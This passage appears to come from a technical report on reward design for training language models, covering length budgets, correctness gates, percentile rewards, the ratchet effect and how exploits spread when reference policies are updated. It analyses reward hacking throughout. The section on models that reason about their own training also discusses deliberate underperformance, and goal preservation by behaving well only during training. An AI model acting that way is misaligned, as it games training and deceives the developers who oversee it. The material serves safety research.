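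Liu, Zhou and colleagues add a floor in LASER-D, their adaptive version of LASER. It recalculates its length targets periodically, for example every 20 steps, from the policy's responses to about 500 problems. For each difficulty level, the target is the shortest limit at which the estimated number of correct answers is at least one. This estimate is the share of responses that fit within the limit, multiplied by a fixed count of correct answers. With eight responses per problem, that count is 6 for easy problems, 3 for medium ones and 1 for hard ones.

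The target must therefore cover at least a sixth of responses on easy problems, a third on medium ones and all of them on hard ones. In effect, it is a percentile of the policy's own response lengths, but it cannot go below a fixed minimum chosen by the designer. That minimum still affected the outcome, since lowering it from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length from 3,520 to 2,862 tokens and its average accuracy from 60.3% to 57.5%.

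*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* sets a minimum and a maximum for the budget, and applies the length penalty only if a group contains at least two acceptable outputs of clearly different lengths. The penalty's weight rises when outputs exceed the budget by more than a set amount on average, and falls otherwise. That amount is relative to the budget, so the weight falls when lengths are close together, however long or short the outputs are. Only the minimum budget sets an absolute lower limit.

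The report compares versions of the reward after the same amount of training. The last three compute a budget from each group, and each adds a feature to the version above it.

| Reward | Quality | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 62 tokens |
| Length penalty on every output | 64.8% | 0 |
| Penalty on acceptable outputs over a fixed budget | 74.0% | 42 |
| Budget from the group's own outputs | 75.2% | 24 |
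| Adjustable penalty weight | 75.7% | 20 |
| Quality multiplied by a length discount, with protection for better outputs | 78.6% | 14 |

In this comparison, a self-calibrated budget made reasoning much shorter than the fixed budget did, without lowering the quality score. But the scores apparently come from the same evaluator that supplied the training reward, so they may not reveal evaluator errors that the policy learned to exploit. The last version was still improving when the comparison ended, so it is unclear whether its budget would have settled.

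This system recalculates its budget for every group. NVIDIA's length term for Nemotron 3 Nano also compares responses within the current group, and so does the reward for Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe it. Designers can instead estimate a budget once from the untrained model and then freeze it, as with the 12,000-token budget in the HMPO comparison.

### When the budget falls but the answers barely change

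In *The Halt Vector*'s experiments, length budgets changed much more than answer lengths did. The budget for each problem started at the median length of the model's correct answers, then moved toward the earliest point at which the untrained model could give the right answer if interrupted. No correct answer, however long, scored below a wrong one.

During training, the budgets fell by 30% to 60%, and shorter correct answers consistently got higher advantages. But the best of these budgets shortened reasoning by only 4.5%, less than a plain global penalty did, and the one trained on the full problem set shortened it by only 0.3%. The accuracy differences between these models were within the sampling error of about four points.

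Even with the plain penalty, the median response was 7.7% longer after training than before, and the reduction in length came from the longest responses. The paper's explanation is that one score for thousands of tokens gives the policy little information about where it should have stopped. A second attempt, with a more consistent penalty and a target at the 20th percentile of correct lengths, gave the same result.

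Because of their schedule, these budgets are only a partial test of one that follows the policy's own answers. Unlike HMPO, they also never gave a long correct answer the same score as a wrong one. This difference may help explain why HMPO shortened answers so much more, although the experiments also used different models and training data.

### What a correctness gate prevents

A correctness gate gives the length reward only to correct answers, which removes the incentive described earlier to fail in fewer tokens. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B without this gate, penalizing length in right and wrong answers alike. The model's answers first got shorter with no loss of accuracy, but then their average length began to rise, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. The researchers suggest that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution.

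In the RecGPT-Mobile-V2 comparison, the ungated penalty looked good at first, with 72.8% quality and a median of six reasoning tokens. By the end, almost no output contained any reasoning. The predicted searches were still well worded (0.81 for expression) but fit the shopper's behavior poorly (0.39). The next version restored quality to 74.0%, but it introduced both a gate and a fixed budget, so the comparison cannot show how much of the recovery came from the gate.

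Some length rewards are only partly gated on correctness. The Kimi k1.5 formula gives no bonus to a short wrong answer but penalizes a long one, so if every answer in a group is wrong, the update still favors the shorter ones.

Even a full gate doesn't prevent a policy from losing reasoning it needs to answer correctly. Suppose one method always solves a problem but takes more tokens than the current median, while a shorter method works 30% of the time. With the budget held at that median, HMPO gives the reliable method an average reward of 0 and the shorter one between 0.24 and 0.30. The policy therefore earns more by switching to the less accurate method, even though only correct answers are rewarded.

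An additive version, which gives one point for correctness and adds the length reward, would give the reliable method 1 and the shorter method at most 0.6. Zheng and colleagues tested such a version, and at step 16 its accuracy was slightly lower than the standard version's, at 80.8% against 82.8%. In these single runs, the danger in the example didn't outweigh other effects that early in training.

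Liu, Zhou and colleagues found clearer harm from a different gated reward, which applied only to correct answers and favored those that were short for their group. They report that accuracy on the training problems initially fell while the total reward rose, which they describe as reward hacking through overly short answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the original model scored 83.9%. Models trained with four strengths of this reward scored between 74.4% and 78.1%, while those trained with LASER's fixed targets scored between 83.6% and 85.6%.

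The harm was greatest on easier problems. Accuracy on the harder AIME problems ranged from 25.0% to 30.2%, compared with 28.9% originally. This fits the earlier point that when every answer in a group is correct, only length affects the update.

A gate also cannot limit shortening to the problems where it was safe, because the same parameters produce every answer. Zheng and colleagues trained only on math, but their model's answers to programming problems shrank from about 49,000 tokens to 19,000. Programming accuracy had barely changed at the checkpoint they chose, but further training on easy problems could remove steps that harder ones need. If the policy then stops solving a hard problem altogether, the gate gives every answer sampled for it zero reward, so the problem no longer produces an update that could restore those steps.

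## Can a policy gain by keeping its own bar low?

A policy could gain by keeping its own bar low if its present performance set the threshold for later rewards and its training credited those rewards to its present responses. Standard updates compare each response only with the current threshold, so a weak response gets a low advantage even if it makes later thresholds easier to beat. A threshold can still end up too low without the policy aiming for that, and a model that reasons about its own training might underperform deliberately to lower later thresholds, even though the update doesn't reward it for doing so.

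### Competing with a buffer of past scores

Ranked Reward, the box-packing method of Laterre and colleagues, sets its threshold directly from past scores. The program solves 50 problems per training iteration and the buffer holds 250 scores, so each score affects the threshold for about five iterations. A packing's score is the cost of an ideal bin divided by the cost of the bin the program used, so a perfect packing scores 1.

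A packing earns +1 for beating a chosen percentile of the buffer, −1 for falling short, and +1 or −1 at random for a tie. If every packing scored 0.96, each new one would tie with the threshold, so the program's average reward would be zero, and only better packings could raise it. If ties always earned +1, the program would already get the highest possible reward without improving.

Laterre and colleagues compared three percentiles on two- and three-dimensional problems. During training on ten items, the 75th percentile did best in both. They also tested the trained networks without the look-ahead search that normally guides them, and got these average scores:

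| Threshold in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every percentile beat the raw score by a wide margin. In two dimensions, the differences were small, and the 75th percentile did worse than the raw score at all four problem sizes tested, even though it had led during training. The 50th percentile performed best on larger problems.

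The makeup of the buffer may explain why the percentiles led to different training results. On the ten-item 2D problems, the best imperfect packing scored 0.96, so the raw reward barely distinguished it from a perfect one. A threshold at the 50th percentile gave +1 to the top half of the buffer, including many imperfect packings. At the 75th percentile, almost only perfect packings received +1. The 90th percentile produced few wins early on, which probably slowed learning.

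None of these thresholds rewards the program for staying bad. If the distribution of its scores stays the same and ties are rare, a quarter of the scores beat the 75th percentile, and the average reward is −0.5 whether the packings are good or poor. The program can earn a higher average only while its scores are improving, or by finding perfect packings, which always earn +1.

A policy could therefore collect more reward by improving slowly. Suppose a policy that always scores 0.80 could jump straight to 0.95. It would win about 62 times, until the better scores made up more than a quarter of the buffer, and then average zero reward. If it instead improved by 0.001 per problem, it would collect about 150 extra wins on the way to 0.95, or about 1,500 with steps of 0.0001. A policy that maximized its total reward over all of training would take the smallest steps it could, at least until perfect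 packings came within reach.

### The ratchet effect

Economists know this problem as the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls using current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that does better this year earns more but gets a harder target next year, so it has to weigh one against the other.

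Suppose a worker can make 120 units a month and has a quota of 100. Each unit above the quota earns a $1 bonus and takes effort the worker values at $0.25. Next month's quota will equal this month's output, but won't drop below 100. The worker plans to make 120 units in the second month and has to decide how many to make in the first.

| First month's output | First bonus | Second quota | Second bonus | Cost of effort | Total |
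|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 units | $20 | 120 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 100 units | $0 | 100 | $20 | $5 | $15 |

The bonuses add up to $20 either way, because every extra unit in the first month raises the second quota by one. The extra effort earns nothing overall, so the worker does better to hold back.

Whether holding back is better depends on how much the worker cares about the second month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars now, working fully in both months is worth 15 − 5δ and holding back is worth 15δ. Holding back is better only when δ is above 0.75. A worker who cares only about the current month has a δ of zero and makes 120 units.

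Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who knows less about a firm's production than the firm does. The planner learns from the firm's output, revises the incentive scheme, and cannot commit in advance to how it will do so. Firms then produce less to avoid more demanding schemes later. Tirole and Laffont (1988) analyzed a two-period version in which performance depends on the agent's ability, which only the agent knows, and effort, which the employer cannot observe. The agent may also quit before the second period.

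An own-sample threshold is closer to Weitzman's model, which has an explicit rule for setting targets. The designer of a training run can commit to a rule by writing it into the code beforehand, but the ratchet remains if that rule raises the bar after good performance. To remove it, the designer would have to commit to a bar that doesn't respond to performance, such as a budget estimated once and then frozen.

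Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments with people. The effects nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labor market, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a dynamic model to show that the tests in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

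### What the update leaves out

A policy trained with standard updates is in the position of the worker with a δ of zero. Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the policy's parameters at two successive training steps, b_1 and b_2 the thresholds at those steps, and R(θ, b) the average reward for parameters θ under threshold b. The total reward over the two steps is

R(θ_1, b_1) + R(θ_2, b_2).

Suppose the responses from the first step determine b_2, and set aside the way θ_1 also affects θ_2. The derivative of the total with respect to θ_1 is then

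∂R(θ_1, b_1)/∂θ_1 + ∂R(θ_2, b_2)/∂b_2 · db_2/dθ_1.

The first term is the effect on the current reward. The second is the gain or loss from changing the next threshold, which corresponds to the worker's concern about next month's quota. A standard policy-gradient update uses only the first term. For example, Wei and colleagues' objective for LEAD combines the advantages from current groups with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, but it has no term for the length targets at later steps.

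The omission matters even when holding back would increase total reward. In a version of Ranked Reward with its threshold at the 25th percentile, a program that always scores 0.96 could deliberately produce 63 packings that score 0.90. It would lose 63 points and pull the threshold down to 0.90. It could then return to 0.96 and win about 187 times before the threshold recovered, for a net gain of about 124. But training would label each of the 63 poor packings −1 and each of the later good ones +1, so the program would learn to avoid the poor packings even though they made the later wins possible.

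With the threshold at the 75th percentile, the same tactic would lose points overall, because the policy would need about 188 poor packings to lower the threshold and would then get only about 62 wins.

When the threshold comes from the current group instead of a buffer, a response can affect later thresholds only by changing the policy's parameters. As the tournament analysis showed, GRPO also gives a response less credit for loosening its group's budget. Neither effect therefore encourages the policy to perform worse than it can.

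The length experiments by Zheng and colleagues fit this account. Under their median budget, the policy kept shortening its answers even after its accuracy had begun to fall sharply. A policy that planned ahead could have earned more by staying near the lengths at which it still solved most problems. Unlike the worker, this policy didn't hold back to keep its bar low. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments weren't testing for a ratchet effect.

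### Training setups that would restore the motive

The worker's motive would return if training credited an action with rewards that depend on a later, easier threshold. This could happen within a single episode, for example if an agent makes two attempts at a task and is rewarded only for improving from the first to the second. Scores of 0.8 and 0.8 would earn nothing, while scores of 0.2 and 0.8 would earn 0.6. Reinforcement learning for agents often credits early actions with later rewards, which here would teach the agent to do badly on its first attempt. Adding a reward for the first attempt's own score would cancel the gain, because both sequences would then earn 0.8 in total.

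Selection between training runs could also favor a policy that keeps its bar low. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a policy with different settings and keeps the one with the highest total training reward. With a threshold like Ranked Reward's, this might be a version that improved in many small steps, even though no single update favored slow improvement. Choosing between versions by their scores on a separate test avoids this problem, and most of the experiments described so far compared models that way.

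Both cases follow from the arithmetic and are not reports of observed behavior.

### A lax budget without a motive

A threshold can be too easy even if nothing rewards the policy for keeping it easy. If the policy's correct answers are all about equally long, LEAD's length target will match that length, even if much of the text is unnecessary. The length score then varies little, so LEAD may give it less weight, and the answers can stop getting shorter.

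Wei and colleagues checked how often this might be happening. In the last 100 updates of a training run, 8,877 of 12,800 groups had at least four correct answers out of eight. Among these, they counted the groups whose correct answers were both long on average and close in length. They measured closeness as the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean.

| Mean length of correct answers | Spread of 5% or less | 10% or less | 15% or less | 20% or less |
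|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,500 tokens | 0.35% | 4.66% | 15.51% | 26.79% |
| At least 2,000 tokens | 0.27% | 2.51% | 7.25% | 12.40% |
| At least 2,500 tokens | 0.20% | 1.17% | 3.18% | 4.88% |

At the middle setting (2,000 tokens and a 10% spread), the test flagged 223 groups, or 2.51%. The median gap in length between the shortest correct answer and the group's mean was 22.4%, and only 3.85% of groups had a gap of 10% or less.

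The policy had usually not settled on a single length, but that doesn't show how much slack remained. The share of flagged groups ranges from 0.20% to 26.79% depending on the cutoffs. The answers in a flagged group might need every token, and those in an unflagged group might all be padded by different amounts. The test also leaves out the 31% of groups with fewer than four correct answers, which tend to come from harder problems.

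Measuring slack requires knowing the shortest sufficient length for each problem, which is unknown. One estimate comes from the method in *The Halt Vector*, which interrupts a model to see whether it can already answer correctly. But a model that can answer early when interrupted may still be unable to stop there reliably by itself.

### Longer answers on unsolved problems

LEAD has a second feature that appears to reward a policy for keeping its bar low. If none of a problem's eight answers is correct, there are no correct answers whose lengths can be averaged, so the target becomes the maximum response length of 4,000 tokens. Each response's length score is then its length divided by 4,000, so the longest wrong answer gets the highest length score. Wei and colleagues accept this pressure toward longer answers because the policy may need more reasoning to find a solution.

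Take four of these wrong answers, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Considered as a group of their own, they get length scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The normalized length advantages are −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. At the start of training, the length score has a weight of 0.5, so the longest answer's advantage is +0.58. Once the weight has dropped to about 0.07, it is +0.08. (LEAD then rescales advantages across the batch.)

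The rule favors long wrong answers over short wrong ones, but not over correct ones. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its normalized correctness advantage is +2.47. If that answer is at least 1,000 tokens long, the length target also moves to its length, so it gets the best possible length score. A policy is therefore not rewarded for leaving a problem unsolved to keep the target generous.

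Wei and colleagues tested the rule by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, setting the length score to zero for every unsolved group. That model reached 52.06% accuracy on the benchmarks and averaged 3,719 tokens per answer. The corresponding model trained with the rule reached 52.84% and averaged 3,551 tokens. Since its answers were slightly shorter, this comparison gives no sign that the pressure spread to its answers in general.

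The differences are small enough to be chance. LEAD's accuracy had varied by more than 1.5 points when only the order of the training data changed, and this comparison had one run per side. The rule also applied to few groups. In the run that used it, 13.3% of groups had no correct answers over the first 50 steps, and 8.3% had none over steps 361 to 460.

### Models that reason about their own training

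The update doesn't reward a policy for holding back to keep later thresholds low, but a policy that understood how training works might do so anyway. If it expected its current outputs to determine later thresholds, it could decide to hold back, just as the worker does.

There is now evidence for part of this. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reviewed transcripts from standard behavioral tests of the language model GLM-5.3. They found that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models, although nobody had prompted it to and the test environments didn't mention training. In some cases it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce that behavior and lead to more of it later. It also considered what kind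 of agent it wanted to be in future situations when choosing what to do.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals that it believed its developers shared. They warn that the same reasoning could let a model preserve goals its developers don't want, by behaving well during training and differently afterward. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit of reasoning during reinforcement learning about how it would be judged and what would be rewarded.

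The finding concerns which behaviors training would reinforce. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 knew of any threshold computed from its outputs, or that it held back to keep one low. The transcripts also came from evaluations, so they don't show that the reasoning changed a training run. Models have sometimes underperformed on purpose in evaluations, as Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports of GPT-5, but that isn't evidence that they do so in training to lower a reward threshold.

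To keep its bar low, a policy would have to hold back in most of its responses. Ranked Reward sets its threshold at the 75th percentile, so lowering it takes about 188 weak scores out of 250. In GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, if a policy deliberately fails in seven of a group's eight responses and passes in the eighth, the update makes full effort more common, just as it would spread a newly found exploit. The policy escapes this pressure only on problems where it holds back equally in all its responses.

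Developers might not easily notice a model holding back by reading its reasoning. OpenAI reports that by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about how it was being tested or rewarded had become very elaborate in some scenarios, and researchers found it hard to tell even whether the model thought it was in training. Developers could also measure what training favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to holding back, it might show whether the updates were suppressing the behavior, as the arithmetic predicts, or whether something else was sustaining it.

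## How far can a percentile reward limit an exploit?

A percentile reward limits how much an exploit can gain from an extreme score, but an exploit that ranks first still gets the highest reward. If the comparison samples come from a frozen reference policy and training penalizes departures from that policy, a rare exploit can stay fairly rare. But if the trainer replaces the reference with the newly trained policy after each round, the same exploit can make up most of the policy's outputs within a few rounds.

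### What a ranking keeps and discards

A percentile reward depends only on the order of the raw scores. Suppose seven reference answers score 1 through 7. A new answer that scores 7 gets a reward of 1, because no reference answer scores higher. An exploit that scores 36 or 36,000 gets the same reward. An honest answer that scores 4 gets 4/7 regardless of the exploit's score, whereas under GRPO the 36-point exploit distorted the honest answers' advantages.

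Discarding the gaps between scores also has drawbacks. A tiny lead over honest answers can count as much as a huge one, as with GRPO's normalized advantages, so a small error at the top of a reward model's scale matters as much as a large one. An exceptionally good honest answer gets no more reward than one that is slightly better than the rest.

### The limit with a frozen reference

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, puts the percentile reward into a standard objective: the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference. The divergence measures how much more probable the trained policy's responses are under that policy than under the reference, averaged on a logarithmic scale. A larger β means a stronger penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is

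π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_q(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For raw rewards, Z is very hard to estimate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. Percentiles avoid the problem. If there are no ties, the reference policy's own percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

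Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This convenience, not resistance to exploits, was their reason for using percentiles. But the formula also implies a limit on exploits, which they do not derive. If exploits make up the top share h of the reference policy's samples, their percentiles run from 1 − h to 1. Integrating exp(u/β) over that range and dividing by Z gives their share after training:

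(1 − exp(−h/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β)).

No response can become more than about 1/β times as probable as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, that limit is ten times, so exploits that start with h = 0.1% of the probability end with about 1%. Honest answers near the top gain almost as much. The top tenth of the reference policy's samples ends with 63% of the probability, nearly all of it on honest answers.

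If training instead uses raw rewards, with 10 for the exploit and between 0 and 1 for honest answers, the odds of exploiting rise by a factor of at least exp(9/0.1), or about 10^39, so the exploit gets practically all the probability at once. A stronger penalty could prevent this, but keeping the exploit near 1% would require a β of about 3.9 or more. The odds of the best honest answer relative to the worst could then rise by a factor of only 1.3, so the policy would learn very little.

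The limit for the percentile reward depends heavily on β:

| Penalty strength β | Exploit's share before training | Exploit's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.003 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |

Ties can shrink the gap between percentile rewards. If the reference policy passes a pass-or-fail check 5% of the time, a pass gets a percentile reward of 1 and a failure gets 0.95. At β = 0.1, training then raises the pass rate only from 5% to 8%, whereas raw rewards of 1 and 0 would raise it to 99.9%. The percentile reward slows the learning of correct answers as much as it slows an exploit of the check.

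### What QRPO's experiments show

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses, but they did not test whether percentiles limit exploits. DPO learns only from which response is better, SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, and REBEL uses the difference between the two raw rewards. They trained 225 models based on Llama 8B and Mistral 7B with each method. The reward was a score from the reward model ArmoRM for chat, and the share of tests passed for LeetCode programming problems.

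The chat results below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The last row gives the average share of programming tests passed.

| Model and training data | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
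| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama, LeetCode | 32.7% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 26.1% |

Percentile rewards therefore did not prevent good results. But every model learned from responses collected or generated before training. A policy trained this way never gets a reward for a response it has just discovered, so it has little chance to find a new exploit and build on it. Matrenok and colleagues leave training on fresh samples as an open question.

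Most of the best models also came from settings with a weak penalty. At β = 0.003, one of the tested strengths, the formula would allow an exploit to grow from 0.1% to 28%.

The percentiles were also much coarser than in the formula. The best chat models used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the reward is 1 for matching or beating it and 0 otherwise, so an exploit gets no more reward than an honest answer that also beats the reference. Adding reference answers improved results when the training responses came from the reference policy, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, because most of those responses already ranked near the top.

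Length bias is a common exploit in which a model earns higher scores by writing more. Matrenok and colleagues checked for it in the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air by comparing each answer's length with how much training had changed its probability. DPO and SimPO had raised the probability of longer answers more than that of shorter ones, while QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

That result does not support percentiles in particular, because REBEL uses raw reward differences. The researchers' explanation is that methods using ArmoRM's scores directly keep its built-in correction for length bias, while methods that reduce the scores to a preference between two answers lose it. The results on UltraFeedback are less clear. The QRPO-trained Llama won 65.6% of comparisons there before adjusting for length and 49.8% after, a much larger drop than for any other method on that data. This suggests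 that its longer answers accounted for some of its wins.

*InfAlign* (2024) offers more direct support. Its method rescales each reward-model score against the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, then transforms the result to suit how the model will be used. The paper reports that the rescaling reduces reward hacking and improves the standard win rate. Because the reference policy is fixed, these results don't show whether a scale that changes with the policy being trained would have the same benefits.

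### What happens when the reference moves

A frozen comparison, like other fixed thresholds, becomes less useful as the policy improves, because nearly every new answer then gets a percentile close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training in rounds, updating the reference each time. They cite the Llama 3 models, which Meta trained with DPO at β = 0.1 over several rounds, updating the reference model in each.

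Updating the reference removes the limit on exploits. If the policy trained in one round becomes the reference for the next, supplying both the comparison samples and the starting point for the penalty, the exploit's share after one round is its h for the next. The first column of results below comes from applying the formula repeatedly with β = 0.1. The second comes from updating the reference for the penalty but keeping the original comparison samples.

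| Round | Comparison and penalty updated | Only the penalty updated |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 61% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 3.9% |

These figures come from a derivation, not from experiments. The derivation assumes that each round reaches the exact optimum, that the exploit always ranks first, and that nobody corrects the reward between rounds.

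The second column shows that most of the damage comes from updating the comparison samples. With the original samples, the exploit occupies only the top 0.1% of the scale, so honest answers can improve until they earn at most 0.001 less than the exploit. When the current policy supplies the samples, the exploit occupies more of the scale as it spreads. An exploit with share h then has an average percentile of 1 − h/2, while honest answers average (1 − h)/2. The difference is exactly 1/2 at every share, however good the honest answers have become. An exploit under a constantly updated percentile reward therefore spreads like the one in the earlier GRPO analysis, with Δ fixed at 1/2.

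Best-of-N sampling also illustrates the difference. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimal QRPO policy approximates drawing N = 1/β + 1 responses from the reference and returning the highest-scoring one. At β = 0.1, that is the best of 11. If the new policy becomes the reference, the next round picks the best of 11 responses that were each already the best of 11, which amounts to the best of 121. After four rounds, it is the best of 14,641. Updating only the penalty for four rounds is roughly equivalent to picking the best of 41.

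An exploit that does not rank first can become more common and then disappear. Suppose an exploit with a share of 0.1% ranks just below the top tenth of the reference policy's answers. The first round raises its share to 0.37%, but the answers that outrank it now hold 63% of the probability, so the second round cuts its share to about 0.006%. Updating the comparison each round therefore eliminates exploits that good honest answers can outscore, but spreads exploits that they can't.

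### Experiments with updated references

Updating a reference does not always make exploitation worse in practice. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using raw reward-model scores and a penalty for departing from a reference. In some runs they reset the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. A larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, then compared the summaries with reference summaries. These are the win rates:

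| Model | Ordinary penalty | Penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With raw rewards, the optimal policy after i rounds of resets is the same as with one round at a penalty of β/i. But when Ackermann and colleagues only weakened the penalty, they could not match the results with resets, so the path that training takes can matter as much as the optimum. Their explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate.

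These experiments do not contradict the first column of the table because they correspond to the second, where only the penalty moves. Resets were also less helpful on a general instruction-following task, where they beat the ordinary penalty at one of three model sizes (17.4% versus 16.9%) and did worse at the other two.

The calculation also leaves out any correction of the reward between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of training, each of which retrained the reward model with new preference labels on the latest policy's responses. The labels came from a larger reward model instead of people. The gap between the trained reward and the larger model's judgment tended to shrink from round to round, although some remained after the fourth. New labels can reveal that a high-scoring response is bad, which ranking responses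 again by the same scores cannot do.

The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far training could go. Runs that carried over some or all of the previous round's training often failed to recover from early exploitation. Wolf and colleagues did not use percentile rewards, but their result suggests that correcting the reward may come too late for a policy that already relies on an exploit.

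### What theory guarantees for a moving percentile

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) presents a mathematical theory of search methods that covers percentile objectives that move with the policy. These methods sample candidates from a probability distribution, rank them by a score and shift the distribution toward the better ones. They replace each raw score with a weight that depends only on its percentile under the current distribution, so cubing every score, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, does not change how the algorithm behaves.

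Without ties, any distribution's average percentile against itself is 1/2, whether its samples are good or bad, just as the average win rate within a group is fixed. The gradient of a percentile objective like this one would therefore always be zero if it included the update's effect on the scale. To avoid this, Ollivier and colleagues hold the scale fixed while computing each step and update it afterward. In the terms of the tournament analysis, they treat the threshold as given.

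The main guarantee applies when the best share q of samples get weight 1 and the rest get 0, which is similar to Ranked Reward's cutoff at the 75th percentile. Ollivier and colleagues prove that the score separating the best share q from the rest never falls during training. When q is one half, for example, the median score never falls. The proof assumes infinitely many samples and infinitely small steps. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends the guarantee to steps of practical size for some common families of distributions. Its main theorems still assume infinitely many samples, but it also gives a result for large but finite samples.

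This guarantee is needed because beating the previous policy does not by itself prove progress. Suppose policy A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B scores 3, 5 or 7, and policy C scores 1, 6 or 8. B beats A in five of the nine possible pairings, C beats B in five, and A beats C in five. A trainer who moved from A to B to C and back to A would see a win rate above one half at every step but end with the original policy.

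The theorem rules out such a cycle for the cutoff score, but that score is the proxy reward, and the proof assumes nothing about what the designer wants. In the four-round calculation, no percentile of the proxy score falls in any round, yet the policy ends up exploiting 99.8% of the time. The median answer is an exploit from the third round on, which is why it scores higher than before.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover most language-model training. It relies on the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes rather than the parameters. GRPO, as normally used, does not compute this gradient, and a group of eight or sixteen responses is much smaller than the large or unlimited samples these results assume.

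### How much selection is too much

Even with a frozen reference, selecting more aggressively by proxy percentile can eventually make the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this for methods that sample several responses from a model and use a proxy score to choose one, without training it further. The simplest is best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

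Write r(u) for the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile u. The best of n samples has percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

At the hacking threshold, this function stops rising, so its derivative with respect to n is zero.

If an honest answer's true reward equals its percentile, and exploits fill the top 0.1% and have a true reward of 0, then the average true reward of the highest-ranked of n samples is f(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.999^(n+1). As n grows, the first factor increases because selection picks better honest answers, and the second decreases because selection is more likely to pick an exploit. The average peaks when n(n + 1) is about 1/h, where h = 0.001 is the exploits' share of answers, which gives about 31 samples.

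| Best of | Exploit's share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 11 | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 121 | 11% | 0.88 |
| 1,331 | 74% | 0.26 |
| 14,641 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The rows for 11, 121, 1,331 and 14,641 correspond to one, two, three and four rounds with an updated comparison. The first round brings most of the possible improvement, the second goes past the threshold, and after the third the policy is much worse than with no selection. A designer who tested only after the second round would find a policy far better than the original and might keep going.

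The peak also depends on how rare the exploit is. It comes at nine or ten samples when the exploit's share is 1%, and at about 100 when the share is 0.01%. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer therefore allows only about ten times as much selection.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that allows the average true reward only four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" is too strong, because the reward rises and then falls in only one of the four.

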